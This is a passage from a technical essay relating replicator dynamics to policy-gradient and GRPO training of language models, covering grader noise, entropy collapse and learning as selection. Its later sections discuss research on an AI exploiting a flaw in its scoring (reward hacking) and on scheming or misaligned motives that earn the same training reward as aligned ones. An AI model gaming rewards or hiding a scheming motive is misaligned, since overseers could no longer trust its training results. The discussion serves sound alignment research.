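while the rates dᵢ add up to zero. At the maximum, raising any of the rates slightly must have the same net value, which we can call λ, so uᵢ − dᵢ/pᵢ = λ for every action. It follows that dᵢ = pᵢ(uᵢ − λ). These rates add up to zero only if λ is the average payoff ū, and so

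dᵢ = pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

This is the replicator equation. Measuring the movement by the plain squares dᵢ² instead gives the projection dynamics, which arose earlier from running totals with a squared penalty. The table compares the speeds under three measures of distance, for two actions with a payoff gap of 1.

| Squared length of a step | Resulting equation | Speed at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.02 |
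|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes in probabilities | Projection dynamics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared changes in probabilities, each divided by the probability | Replicator equation | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0196 |
| Squared changes in scores | Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.125 | 0.0162 | 0.0008 |

All three move towards the better action, but they differ in how heavily they penalize changing a small probability. For a rare action, a change in score nearly equals the proportional change in probability. Doubling the probability therefore takes about the same step in scores whether it starts at 0.02 or 0.0002, although the learner gains a hundred times less in the second case.

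Biologists knew the principle before machine-learning researchers did. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm trace it to Motoo Kimura, who showed in 1958 that natural selection raises average fitness at the greatest possible rate, given a certain constraint on how the shares can change. Shahshahani and Akin restated this in terms of distance in 1979. The result applies to genes whose carriers, in game-theoretic terms, have identical interests. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proves that in other games, each player's replicator equation is the steepest ascent of that player's own payoff. Because the other players are also changing their strategies, payoffs can still fall, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or cycle, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

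A little algebra explains where the extra factor of probability comes from. The sensitivities of the probabilities to the scores, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and −pᵢpⱼ, form a matrix. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that this matrix also converts payoffs into the natural gradient of the probabilities. The replicator equation therefore multiplies the payoffs by the matrix once. The ordinary gradient uses it twice, first to turn payoffs into changes of scores and then to turn changes of scores into changes of probabilities. Following the natural gradient cancels one of the two multiplications, and the rule for the scores becomes

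dSᵢ/dt = uᵢ

apart from a constant common to all actions, which softmax ignores. This is exponential weights for a learner that sees every payoff.

### Cross's rule as a natural gradient

A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took can't compute the gradient, but it can estimate it. Ronald Williams published the standard method, REINFORCE, in 1992. After each trial, the learner changes each parameter by the step size times the payoff times the derivative, with respect to that parameter, of the logarithm of the probability of the action it took. If it took action i and the parameters are softmax scores, the derivative is 1 − pᵢ for its own score and −pⱼ for the others, so

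Sᵢ becomes Sᵢ + αr(1 − pᵢ)

Sⱼ becomes Sⱼ − αr pⱼ, for every other action j

Cross's rule makes these same changes to the probabilities instead of the scores. In the first section's example, with a step size of 0.1, Cross's rule moved the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.470, 0.342 and 0.188. REINFORCE adds the same amounts, −0.030, +0.042 and −0.012, to the scores, and the probabilities become 0.487, 0.314 and 0.198.

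Williams also observed that linear reward-inaction, the engineers' form of Cross's rule, is a special case of REINFORCE with scaled step sizes. For two actions this is easy to check. Let the only parameter be p, the probability of the first action. The derivative of the relevant logarithm is 1/p if the learner takes the first action and −1/(1 − p) if it takes the second. With a step size of αp(1 − p), p changes by

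αr(1 − p) after the first action, and −αrp after the second

which is Cross's rule. The scaling factor p(1 − p) is also exactly what the natural gradient prescribes, because the squared length of a step with two actions is (dp)²/[p(1 − p)]. With more than two actions, the natural-gradient version of REINFORCE is still Cross's rule, though the correction then involves all the probabilities together. If the step size were constant instead, the expected change in p would be proportional to u₁ − u₂ alone, and the learner would need some other device to keep p between zero and one.

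Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same conclusion from the expected change in action probabilities. Their gradient learner is given the payoffs and changes its probabilities directly, comparing each action's payoff with the unweighted average payoff across actions. When they weighted each action's update by its probability, and weighted the average payoff in the same way, they obtained the equation for Cross's rule.

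### When two actions are equally good

Suppose two actions are equally good and every other action is worse. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at the rate u₁ − u₂, which is zero, so the ratio between the two best actions never changes. Under the ordinary gradient, the logarithm changes at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(u* − ū)

where u* is the payoff of the two best actions. The second bracket is positive as long as some worse action has any probability, which is always true under softmax. If action 1 starts out more likely than action 2, the ratio therefore rises, and it can't turn around, because it rises at every moment when it is above one. The research group Geodesic, which calls this effect "rich-get-richer", gives essentially this proof.

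Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies with one score each, which is mathematically the same as a choice among actions. Their proof uses the reciprocals vᵢ = exp(−Sᵢ), which change at the rate

dvᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ − ū)/Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The rate depends on an action's payoff but not on its probability, so v₁ and v₂ fall in step and the difference c = v₂ − v₁ stays constant. The ratio of the probabilities is

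p₁/p₂ = v₂/v₁ = 1 + c/v₁

and it rises because v₁ falls.

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that the probabilities of all the worse actions go to zero, but they left open whether the less frequent of the two best actions also disappears. It does. The rates pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) add up to zero over all actions, so the sum of the scores and the product of all the vᵢ stay constant. By their proof, vᵢ grows without limit for every worse action, so the product v₁v₂ must go to zero. Since v₂ is always larger than c, v₁ goes to zero and p₁/p₂ goes to infinity.

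The next table follows a learner that initially takes the two best actions with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, and a single worse action with probability 0.90.

| Probability of taking either of the best actions | Replicator equation: p₁ and p₂ | Ordinary gradient: p₁ and p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.060 and 0.040 | 0.060 and 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.300 and 0.200 | 0.346 and 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.540 and 0.360 | 0.735 and 0.165 |
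| 99% | 0.594 and 0.396 | 0.915 and 0.075 |
| 99.9% | 0.599 and 0.400 | 0.972 and 0.027 |

Much of the divergence comes after the learner is already choosing well. The last stages are slow because the shortfall u* − ū shrinks only in inverse proportion to time.

These results hold for the exact gradient. Geodesic also simulated learners that estimate the gradient from a finite group of trials at each step, starting with equal probabilities for the two best actions. The exact gradient would keep the two equal, but individual runs ended with very different mixtures, depending on which action came up early by chance. The runs varied less with larger groups and smaller steps. A Cross learner also ends up with only one of two equally good actions, but sampling is the only cause, and over any fixed time the effect vanishes as the steps shrink. With the ordinary gradient, smaller steps reduce the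 effect of chance, but the initially more frequent action keeps its advantage.

An early lead can also hold back a better action. In another of Geodesic's examples, an AI can complete a task faithfully, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, which always succeeds. Suppose it takes the faithful route with probability 0.6, exploits the flaw with probability 0.01, and otherwise fails and earns nothing. The average payoff is 0.49. Under the replicator equation, the exploit gains probability at a rate of 0.0051. Under the ordinary gradient, it loses probability at a rate of 0.0003, even though it is the best action, because the faithful route's score is rising about 36 times as fast as its own. Once failures are rare enough, the exploit starts to gain. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that only the best actions survive, so with enough training the exploit takes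 over. A low initial probability therefore delays the exploit much longer under the ordinary gradient than under the replicator equation, but does not prevent it under either.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

The extra factor of probability does the most harm when payoffs change and an action the learner has nearly abandoned becomes the best one. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues demonstrated this with Matching Pennies in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2020). The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner won 1 for a match and lost 1 otherwise. After each round, it saw what every action would have earned. Always playing tails would have earned an average of 0.2 per round.

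The total shortfall of exponential weights was nearly constant, however many rounds were played. The shortfall of the softmax gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when Hennes and colleagues tuned the step size for each length of game. They then added a third action that always forfeited the round. With this action available, the softmax gradient's shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of exponential weights stayed constant.

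When the opponent switches, the gradient learner is playing heads almost every time. The score of tails rises slowly because tails has a low probability. The score of heads falls slowly because heads earns −1 and the average payoff is now only slightly higher. The learner also stops lowering the score of the forfeit, which is rare and no worse than heads, so forfeiting becomes more likely for a time.

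The remedy is a change to one line of the algorithm. In an ordinary policy gradient, a network with parameters θ moves θ by the step size times the sum, over all actions, of

(the gradient of pᵢ with respect to θ) × (uᵢ − ū)

Neural Replicator Dynamics uses the gradient of the score Sᵢ in place of the gradient of pᵢ. With one free score per action, each score then changes by α(uᵢ − ū), which is the exponential weights update. Hennes and colleagues proved that the rule applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient everywhere else. This avoids inverting the Fisher matrix of the whole network, which takes a great deal of computation for large networks, but if actions share parameters, the probabilities no longer follow the replicator equation exactly. The rule also needs an estimated payoff for every action, including those the learner seldom takes, so the learner must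 train a second function to estimate these payoffs. Since the scores can grow without limit, Hennes and colleagues skip any update that would push a score past a set threshold.

In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose payoffs changed every 1,000 updates, the new rule's average strategy approached the equilibrium in each of three phases, while the ordinary gradient's average strategy stopped improving. Hennes and colleagues then trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and the card game Goofspiel, reversing the sign of all rewards every 330,000 updates without resetting the networks. Across 40 random initializations per game, the new rule converged faster and ended up less exploitable in all three games. They added an entropy term to both methods and tuned it separately for each.

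These tests compared the new rule only with the ordinary softmax gradient, and they used the kind of reversal that slows the ordinary gradient most. The results support the explanation for its slow adaptation, but they don't establish that the new rule is better in general. DeepMind later used the new rule in DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts at the board game Stratego in 2022.

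### Training on examples

The natural gradient gives a replicator equation for any smooth function of the probabilities, whether or not it involves reward. If F is the function to increase and Fᵢ its derivative with respect to pᵢ, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [Fᵢ − (p₁F₁ + … + pₙFₙ)]

*Higher coordination with less control* (2009) used this formula to maximize how much successive sensor readings reveal about one another. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) shows that when F is the average payoff, Fᵢ is the payoff uᵢ and the formula becomes the usual replicator equation. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) uses the formula to model the training of a reasoning system, with a function that rewards varied solutions as well as correct ones, and proves that the policy converges to a unique mixture. The model assumes natural-gradient training. Ordinary gradient training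 has the same rest points among policies that give every action some probability, but it generally takes a different path to them.

Supervised learning, in which a learner sees examples of the right answer and receives no payoffs, is another case. Let qᵢ be the share of examples in which the answer is i. The usual objective is the average logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the answer in each example:

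F = q₁ ln p₁ + … + qₙ ln pₙ

Its derivative with respect to pᵢ is qᵢ/pᵢ, and the weighted average of these derivatives is q₁ + … + qₙ = 1. The natural gradient is therefore

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = qᵢ − pᵢ

The middle expression is a replicator equation in which an answer's fitness is its target share divided by its current share. If 70 per cent of the examples have the first of two answers and the learner gives each answer a probability of one half, the fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.6. As the learner's probability for the first answer rises, that answer's fitness falls, and at the target shares both fitnesses are 1. Unlike in the usual replicator equation, an answer that starts with zero probability can still appear if it occurs in the examples, because its fitness is infinite.

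Applied to one example at a time, this is the linear rule that produces probability matching in prediction experiments, so the learner eventually gives the first answer about 70 per cent of the time.

Ordinary gradient training on examples changes the scores, not the probabilities, at the rate qᵢ − pᵢ. With two answers, the first answer's probability changes at the rate 2p(1 − p)(q − p), so an answer with a probability of 0.02 again gains probability about 25 times more slowly than under the natural gradient.

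Hennes and colleagues proved that an ordinary policy-gradient step is a supervised step of this kind. Its targets are the probabilities the learner would have after one step of the replicator equation. In the three-action example with a step size of 0.1, the targets are 0.4920, 0.3072 and 0.2008. One gradient step towards them moves the learner's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.4968, 0.3027 and 0.2005, less than half of the way for the first two actions.

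## Neural networks and language models trained by reinforcement

The equations in the previous section give each action its own score, which training can change without affecting the other scores. A neural network instead computes all its outputs from the same parameters, so an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to questions that never came up in training.

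### Outputs that share parameters

A language model receives a prompt and writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Here an action is a whole reply, or output. Let pᵢ be the probability of output i and uᵢ its average reward. The ordinary policy gradient moves the parameters in the direction

the sum, over all outputs j, of pⱼ(uⱼ − ū) × (the gradient of ln pⱼ)

A small step changes ln pᵢ by the dot product of that step with the gradient of ln pᵢ, so

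d(ln pᵢ)/dt = the sum, over all outputs j, of pⱼ(uⱼ − ū) Kᵢⱼ

The number Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the gradients of ln pᵢ and ln pⱼ. It measures how similarly the two outputs depend on the parameters. If it is large and positive, reward for output j also makes output i more likely. So an output's growth rate is a weighted sum of the excess rewards of all outputs, not just its own. When training uses many prompts, the sum includes the outputs for every prompt, and each output's reward is compared with the average for its own prompt.

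The formula reduces to the replicator equation for every possible set of rewards only if Kᵢᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1 and Kᵢⱼ = −1 for any two different outputs. An output with a probability of 0.001 would need a Kᵢᵢ of 999. With one softmax score per output, Kᵢᵢ is at most 2, which is why rare outputs grow slowly under the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient corrects for the overlaps and gives the replicator equation for any network that can adjust all its output probabilities independently. Language models can't do this because they have far more possible outputs than parameters. Developers also rarely train them with the natural gradient.

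Suppose a model can respond to a question with a long careless answer, a long careful answer or a short answer. Each answer has its own score, but the two long answers also share a parameter that raises or lowers both scores equally.

| Output | Probability | Average reward | Growth rate, replicator equation | Growth rate, separate scores | Growth rate, shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
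| Long, careless | 0.30 | 0.2 | −0.150 | −0.053 | −0.074 |
| Long, careful | 0.05 | 0.6 | +0.250 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
| Short | 0.65 | 0.4 | +0.050 | +0.024 | +0.036 |

The careful answer gets the highest reward, but with the shared parameter it becomes less likely. The model writes careless long answers six times as often as careful ones, and the low reward for the careless answers trains it to write shorter answers. The average reward still rises because the short answer becomes more likely.

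Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the same kind of formula for single tokens and splits the overlap into two parts. One part depends on the internal features that the model computes from the text so far, and the other on how training changes those features. The features of unrelated texts were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the features of two texts have a positive dot product and a token is rewarded after one of them, the first part of the overlap raises the log-probability of that same token after the other text more than that of any other token.

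Tomihari argues that this makes models more confident, since the tokens they sample and get rewarded for are mostly ones that were already likely. This explanation is incomplete, because if every output earned the same positive reward, the increases and decreases would cancel on average, as they do under Cross's rule. Confidence grows on average only if the outputs that were already likely tend to earn higher rewards than the rest, or if something other than the reward favours common outputs.

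Shared parameters can also help a model learn something new. In practice, a model with separate scores can't learn an output that it never samples, but a network can make such an output more likely by earning rewards for similar ones. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents had to learn to switch to another action after their own failures, in games with several different rules. Each success, under any rule, strengthened the same mechanism for switching. Above a threshold, the agents learned to switch and did so across rules, while below it they kept their old habit. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. The experiments used one family of training algorithms and small artificial games.

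### Graders that make mistakes

Many developers now train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, and a grader scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the results as weights in a policy-gradient step. If two outputs out of eight pass, each passing output gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing output gets −0.58.

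*Rate or Fate?* examines the effects of an unreliable grader. It groups the possible outputs for a prompt into modes, such as recurring solution methods, and treats each mode as an action with its own softmax score. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out parameter sharing.

Let b be the total probability of the wrong modes. The grader passes a fraction TPR of right answers (the true positive rate) and a fraction FPR of wrong ones (the false positive rate). Their difference is J = TPR − FPR. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, so if σ is the standard deviation of the marks, the replicator equation gives

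db/dt = −(J/σ) b(1 − b)

For GRPO, the paper derives

db/dt = −(J/σ) b²(1 − b)² C

where C is the sum of the squared shares of the right modes among right answers, plus the same sum for the wrong modes. With one mode of each kind, C is 2.

In both equations, wrong answers spread when J is negative, meaning that the grader passes them more often than right ones. This reversal follows from selection itself, because wrong answers then earn more reward and any monotone learning rule would move towards them. The paper's claim that noise affects the rate of learning but not its outcome also follows from selection, since a poor grader only delays the result as long as J is positive.

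The softmax factor lengthens the delay, most of all when right answers are rare.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, with eight outputs per problem. They flipped some of the grader's marks at random, trained for 1,410 steps and repeated each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

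| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, although only one condition had a negative J. The equation also accounts for the gap between the two conditions with J = 0.3. At the model's initial success rate, σ is 0.19 if the grader fails right programs and 0.44 if it passes wrong ones, so learning begins more than twice as fast in the first case. (The paper instead cites the rates of convergence late in training, which favour the other condition.)

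The equation doesn't explain the speed of the collapse. For a single prompt at these success rates, it implies that the fall from 12.8 to 0.16 per cent should take about 2,000 times as long as the rise from 12.8 to 20.8 per cent with a perfect grader, but both happened within the same 1,410 steps. The paper suggests that the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and marked as wrong. Another possible explanation is that prompts share parameters, so a behaviour that ruins programs in general can spread to every prompt at once, whereas the equation treats each prompt separately.

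A common safeguard penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In the paper's equations, this penalty keeps b strictly between 0 and 1 and makes the sudden reversal at J = 0 gradual. But if J is negative, the model still ends up worse than it started.

### Why answers become less varied

The same paper claims that when several methods give right answers, GRPO ends up using only the one that was most common at the start. It calls this "winner takes all". Let yᵢ be the share of method i among right answers. With J positive, the shares change at the rate

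dyᵢ/dt = κ yᵢ [yᵢ − (y₁² + y₂² + …)]

where κ = (J/σ) b(1 − b) is the same for every method. This is a replicator equation in which each method's payoff is its own share. If three methods have shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the sum of squares is 0.345. The third method declines and the other two grow, but the second grows only slightly and will decline once the sum exceeds its share.

This outcome comes from the softmax factor, although the paper attributes it to "GRPO-style replicator dynamics". Under the ordinary replicator equation, methods that earn the same reward keep their relative shares, as the previous section showed. Dividing by σ changes the speed of learning on a prompt but not its path, so the previous section's example of two equally good actions also applies to GRPO. If the penalty at each step measures divergence from the previous policy instead of the starting model, the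 softmax factor disappears and the methods keep their relative shares.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* makes a different prediction for the same algorithm. It models training with the natural gradient and finds that GRPO does not favour any correct solution over another, so variety disappears only through sampling noise. In the same analysis, STaR, which trains a language model on its own correct solutions, quickly settles on one of them, while DPO, which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes all the correct solutions equally likely. GRPO and STaR differ partly because of how the paper represents them. It gives a common solution a higher payoff under STaR, because that solution appears more often in the training data, but leaves this frequency out under GRPO, although ordinary gradient training does take it into account.

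The paper's simulations used 12 artificial solutions, eight of them correct and belonging to three strategies, and ran for 5,000 steps with five random seeds. STaR settled on one solution almost immediately. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to settle with 16 samples per step, and had not settled by the end with 64. This is consistent with drift, which is slower in larger samples. The simulations did not include a language model, so they could not test whether the natural gradient is a realistic assumption.

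The paper adds two terms to the objective to preserve variety. One rewards entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many outputs, and the other penalizes correct solutions that resemble each other. The entropy term alone also keeps some probability on wrong answers. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0 and the entropy term has a weight of 0.1, each wrong answer keeps e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, of the probability of a correct one. That is negligible for one wrong answer, but a million of them would together be about 45 times as likely as one correct answer.

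Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, measured entropy in real language models during training. Whether entropy falls depends on which outputs earn more than average. Under the replicator equation it changes at the rate

dH/dt = −(the sum, over all outputs, of pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) ln pᵢ)

Selection alone can therefore lower entropy, when likely outputs get the most reward, or raise it, when unlikely ones do. Petrenko and colleagues derive a similar formula for policy gradients that includes the overlaps between outputs. If they ignore the overlaps between different outputs, an extra factor of pᵢ appears, which gives common outputs more weight.

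In one study, researchers trained Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B on AppWorld, in which an agent carries out everyday tasks with software tools. They also trained the smaller model on competition mathematics. Training with GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90 per cent. The reduction was much smaller with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Both algorithms follow ordinary gradients, so the softmax factor can't explain the difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't explain it either, since LOOP, a variant without that step, behaved very similarly. The more likely cause is that GRPO and LOOP update the model several times on the same batch of outputs, whereas RLOO samples a new batch for every update.

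Part of the loss came from rounding. GRPO and related algorithms limit how far a token's probability can move before the model samples a new batch. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common 16-bit number format made increases reach this limit too early and decreases too late, which held back rare tokens. After they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under the DAPO algorithm rose rapidly instead of collapsing in the AppWorld runs with the smaller model. They conclude that some reports of entropy collapse may have reflected numerical errors rather than a property of the algorithms.

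Models that kept more entropy during training generally scored higher on test tasks, especially on AppWorld. When Petrenko and colleagues trained models on one task and then on the other, those first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those that had kept their entropy did better. But they measured entropy token by token, and a model can vary its wording while always using the same method. So their results don't show whether one correct method displaces another, as "Rate or Fate?" predicts.

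Test-time reinforcement learning, which has no answer key, rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In a simple version, each answer's payoff is the probability that another sample gives the same answer, so uᵢ = pᵢ. Then even the ordinary replicator equation converges on whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong a pull towards equal probabilities is needed to prevent this. With ten possible answers, the model always settles mostly on one answer if the pull is weaker than 0.1, and always spreads out evenly if it is stronger than 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

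These thresholds are the same for natural and ordinary gradients, as long as the pull and the reward pass through the same gradient calculation. The rest points also stay the same in a network that can adjust its scores independently. But a pull that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can't correct a wrong majority. When Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse. The model then solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but fewer on the first attempt.

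### Motives that earn the same reward

The competing options can be motives as well as answers, if each motive leads to its own pattern of behaviour. Geodesic uses a toy model in which an AI acts on one of three motives, chosen with softmax probabilities. With the ineffective motive, the AI usually fails the task. It succeeds equally often in training with the aligned and misaligned motives, but only the aligned one still leads it to do the task in new situations. Each motive's payoff is the average reward of the behaviour it produces, so the same equations apply to motives as to actions.

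Because the aligned and misaligned motives earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays constant under the replicator equation but shifts towards the more common motive under the ordinary gradient, which Geodesic uses. The next table applies the earlier example of two equally good actions to these two motives, with starting probabilities of 6 and 4 per cent. It shows the probability of the misaligned motive once the AI succeeds 99 per cent of the time, assuming that in training the ineffective motive always fails and the other two always succeed.

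| More common motive at the start | Misaligned, replicator equation | Misaligned, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 40% | 7.5% |
| Misaligned | 59% | 91.5% |

All four cases have the same success rate in training. In Geodesic's simulations, three runs with different starting balances were indistinguishable in training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

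Barzdukas and colleagues set up a related situation in a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it on examples written by two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses to answer those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. Every answer begins with the character's name. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

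They then rewarded correct answers on 480 prompts with label A. The reward did not depend on the name, but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on label B, although the questions were the same under both labels and the model had not forgotten how to answer them. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. This is a clear case of parameter sharing, because the answers under both labels depended on a single choice between Alice and Bob. If the model had separate scores for each prompt, rewards for label A would have left its answers to label B unchanged.

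The same thing happened in larger and less artificial versions. With six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered only questions carrying three of the labels, training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60 per cent on those labels and fell to zero on the rest. In another version, each character refused questions dated after its own cutoff year. Training on questions from 2025 mostly selected the character who answered up to 2025, and further training on 2026 selected the one who answered up to 2026. The model never learned to answer questions from 2027. The basic result also held for three other language models, and when the characters were distinguished by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese rather than by name.

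These experiments show that rewarding one behaviour in training can make an unrewarded behaviour more common elsewhere. They do not test whether training amplifies the more common of two equally rewarded motives, because Alice and Bob earned different rewards on the training questions. Barzdukas and colleagues also built the characters into the model deliberately, and it is unknown whether ordinary training produces anything as distinct. Geodesic says its toy models do not prove that language models will behave the same way.

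The results limit what one can infer about a model's aims from its reward. A high reward is evidence against motives that would have earned less, but it does not distinguish between motives that would have earned the same. It does not imply that the model is trying to obtain reward, since a model that wants to help the user may score just as well.

More training helps only if the motives differ in reward. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might earn slightly less because it sometimes leads the model to defect. If the difference is 0.01 and the scheming motive starts out nine times as common, the replicator equation makes the two equally common after (ln 9)/0.01, or about 220, units of time, which is about 22,000 trials at a step size of 0.01. If the rewards are equal, no amount of training can distinguish them, and one has to look at how the model behaved before reinforcement or test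 it in situations where the motives lead to different actions.

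## Whether the shared equation makes learning a form of selection

Most quantities in the population model have a counterpart in the learner, so learning resembles a competition among actions in which the better ones survive. The table lists the counterparts and where each comparison fails.

| Evolving population | Learner | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a type | Choice probability of an action | A share counts individuals that exist at the same time, but a learner takes one action per trial |
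| Fitness | Payoff | Fitness is a growth rate, while the effect of a payoff depends on the learning rule |
| Inheritance | Choice probabilities that persist from one trial to the next | The learner has no parents or offspring |
| Mutation | Exploration | Mutation can create a new type, but the learner explores a fixed list of actions, and Cross's rule has no separate exploration term |
| Genetic drift in a small population | Chance effects of large steps | The equivalent population size depends on the payoffs as well as on the step size |
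| Fixation | Lock-in | A lost type is gone, but the probability of an abandoned action only approaches zero |

The difference between fitness and payoff matters most. A type with higher fitness grows faster by definition. A payoff comes from outside the learner, and a rule that responds to the square root of the payoff can lead the learner to an action with a lower average payoff. The same difference exists in biology if "payoff" means food, because food affects a type's share only through the offspring it makes possible.

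### The case for learning as selection

Psychologists compared learning with natural selection decades before Börgers and Sarin's theorem. Borgstede's *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* lists versions of the analogy from 1951 onwards. In his 1981 article "Selection by Consequences", B. F. Skinner claimed that natural selection and reinforcement learning are instances of the same causal principle. A rat presses a lever because earlier presses produced food, so past consequences explain behaviour that seems aimed at future ones.

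*Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* notes that such explanations are also called historical. Cross's rule is historical in this sense because every change in the learner's probabilities depends on a payoff the learner has already received. The same work holds that evolutionary explanation applies to behaviour only if one regards it as a population. The rat's population might consist of everything it does in the box in an hour, with lever presses as one type and grooming as another.

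In *A general account of selection* (2001), David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn tried to define selection precisely. They wanted a definition that covered biological evolution, the immune system's response to foreign substances, and operant learning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions, but that also excluded enough to be useful. Their account requires repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some things to replicate more than others. They found that biological evolution and the immune system fit this account fairly easily, and that operant learning was harder to fit.

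A Cross learner clearly has variation and interaction, because it takes different actions on different trials and the environment returns a payoff for each, but it is less clear what replicates.

### Whether anything is copied

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated what became the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how many offspring they have, and offspring must resemble their parents. Choice probabilities are not individuals and have no offspring. A learner that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 does not contain a population of ten members split five, three and two. When it takes the second action and earns a payoff, the probability of the first action falls even though the learner did not try it on that trial.

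One can, however, build a Cross learner out of parts that do meet Lewontin's conditions. Suppose its memory has 10,000 slots, each holding the name of one action. To choose, the learner reads a slot at random. After receiving a payoff r, it overwrites each slot with probability αr, writing in the name of the action it just took. Each other action's share of the slots falls by the fraction αr on average, as Cross's rule requires. The entries differ, the learner copies them, each copy matches the original, and the number of copies depends on the payoff.

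A second learner stores three numbers and updates them by arithmetic, without copying anything. The replicator equation describes both learners, and they would behave almost identically, so an observer could not tell from the equation or their behaviour which one contains a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines a replicator as any entity that is copied. By that definition, the first learner contains replicators and the second does not. Finding out whether an animal's learning meets Lewontin's conditions would require studying how its brain stores and changes its tendencies.

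Some critics consider the question unnecessary. Borgstede reports an argument by Burgos (2019) that evolutionary theory can explain learning without treating it as selection, because natural selection acts on learning mechanisms themselves.

### The Price equation

A more general argument for the selection view starts from an equation George Price published in 1970. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives this equation from the definition of an average.

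Let qᵢ be the share of type i and zᵢ the value of some trait in that type, such as height. After a period of change these become qᵢ′ and zᵢ′. The change in the average trait is the sum of qᵢ′zᵢ′ minus the sum of qᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting the sum of qᵢ′zᵢ gives

Δz̄ = the sum of (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + the sum of qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Now define the relative fitness of type i as wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, so that average fitness is 1. The equation becomes

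Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The first term, which biologists call the effect of selection, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when types with high values of the trait increase their shares. The second term is the average change in the trait within types, weighted by fitness.

The expected motion of a Cross learner fits this equation. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, payoffs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, the relative fitnesses are 0.984, 1.024 and 1.004. If the trait is the payoff, the covariance is 0.00304. This is the expected rise in the learner's average payoff, derived as a variance in the section on maximization.

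But the equation holds for any change, because wᵢ is defined by the change itself. Suppose a learner receives no payoffs and forgets, so that each probability moves a tenth of the way towards one third. The probabilities become 0.483, 0.303 and 0.213. The third action now has the highest relative fitness, 1.067, because it was the rarest. The Price equation describes this change exactly, and the whole change falls in the selection term, even though the third action earned no payoff.

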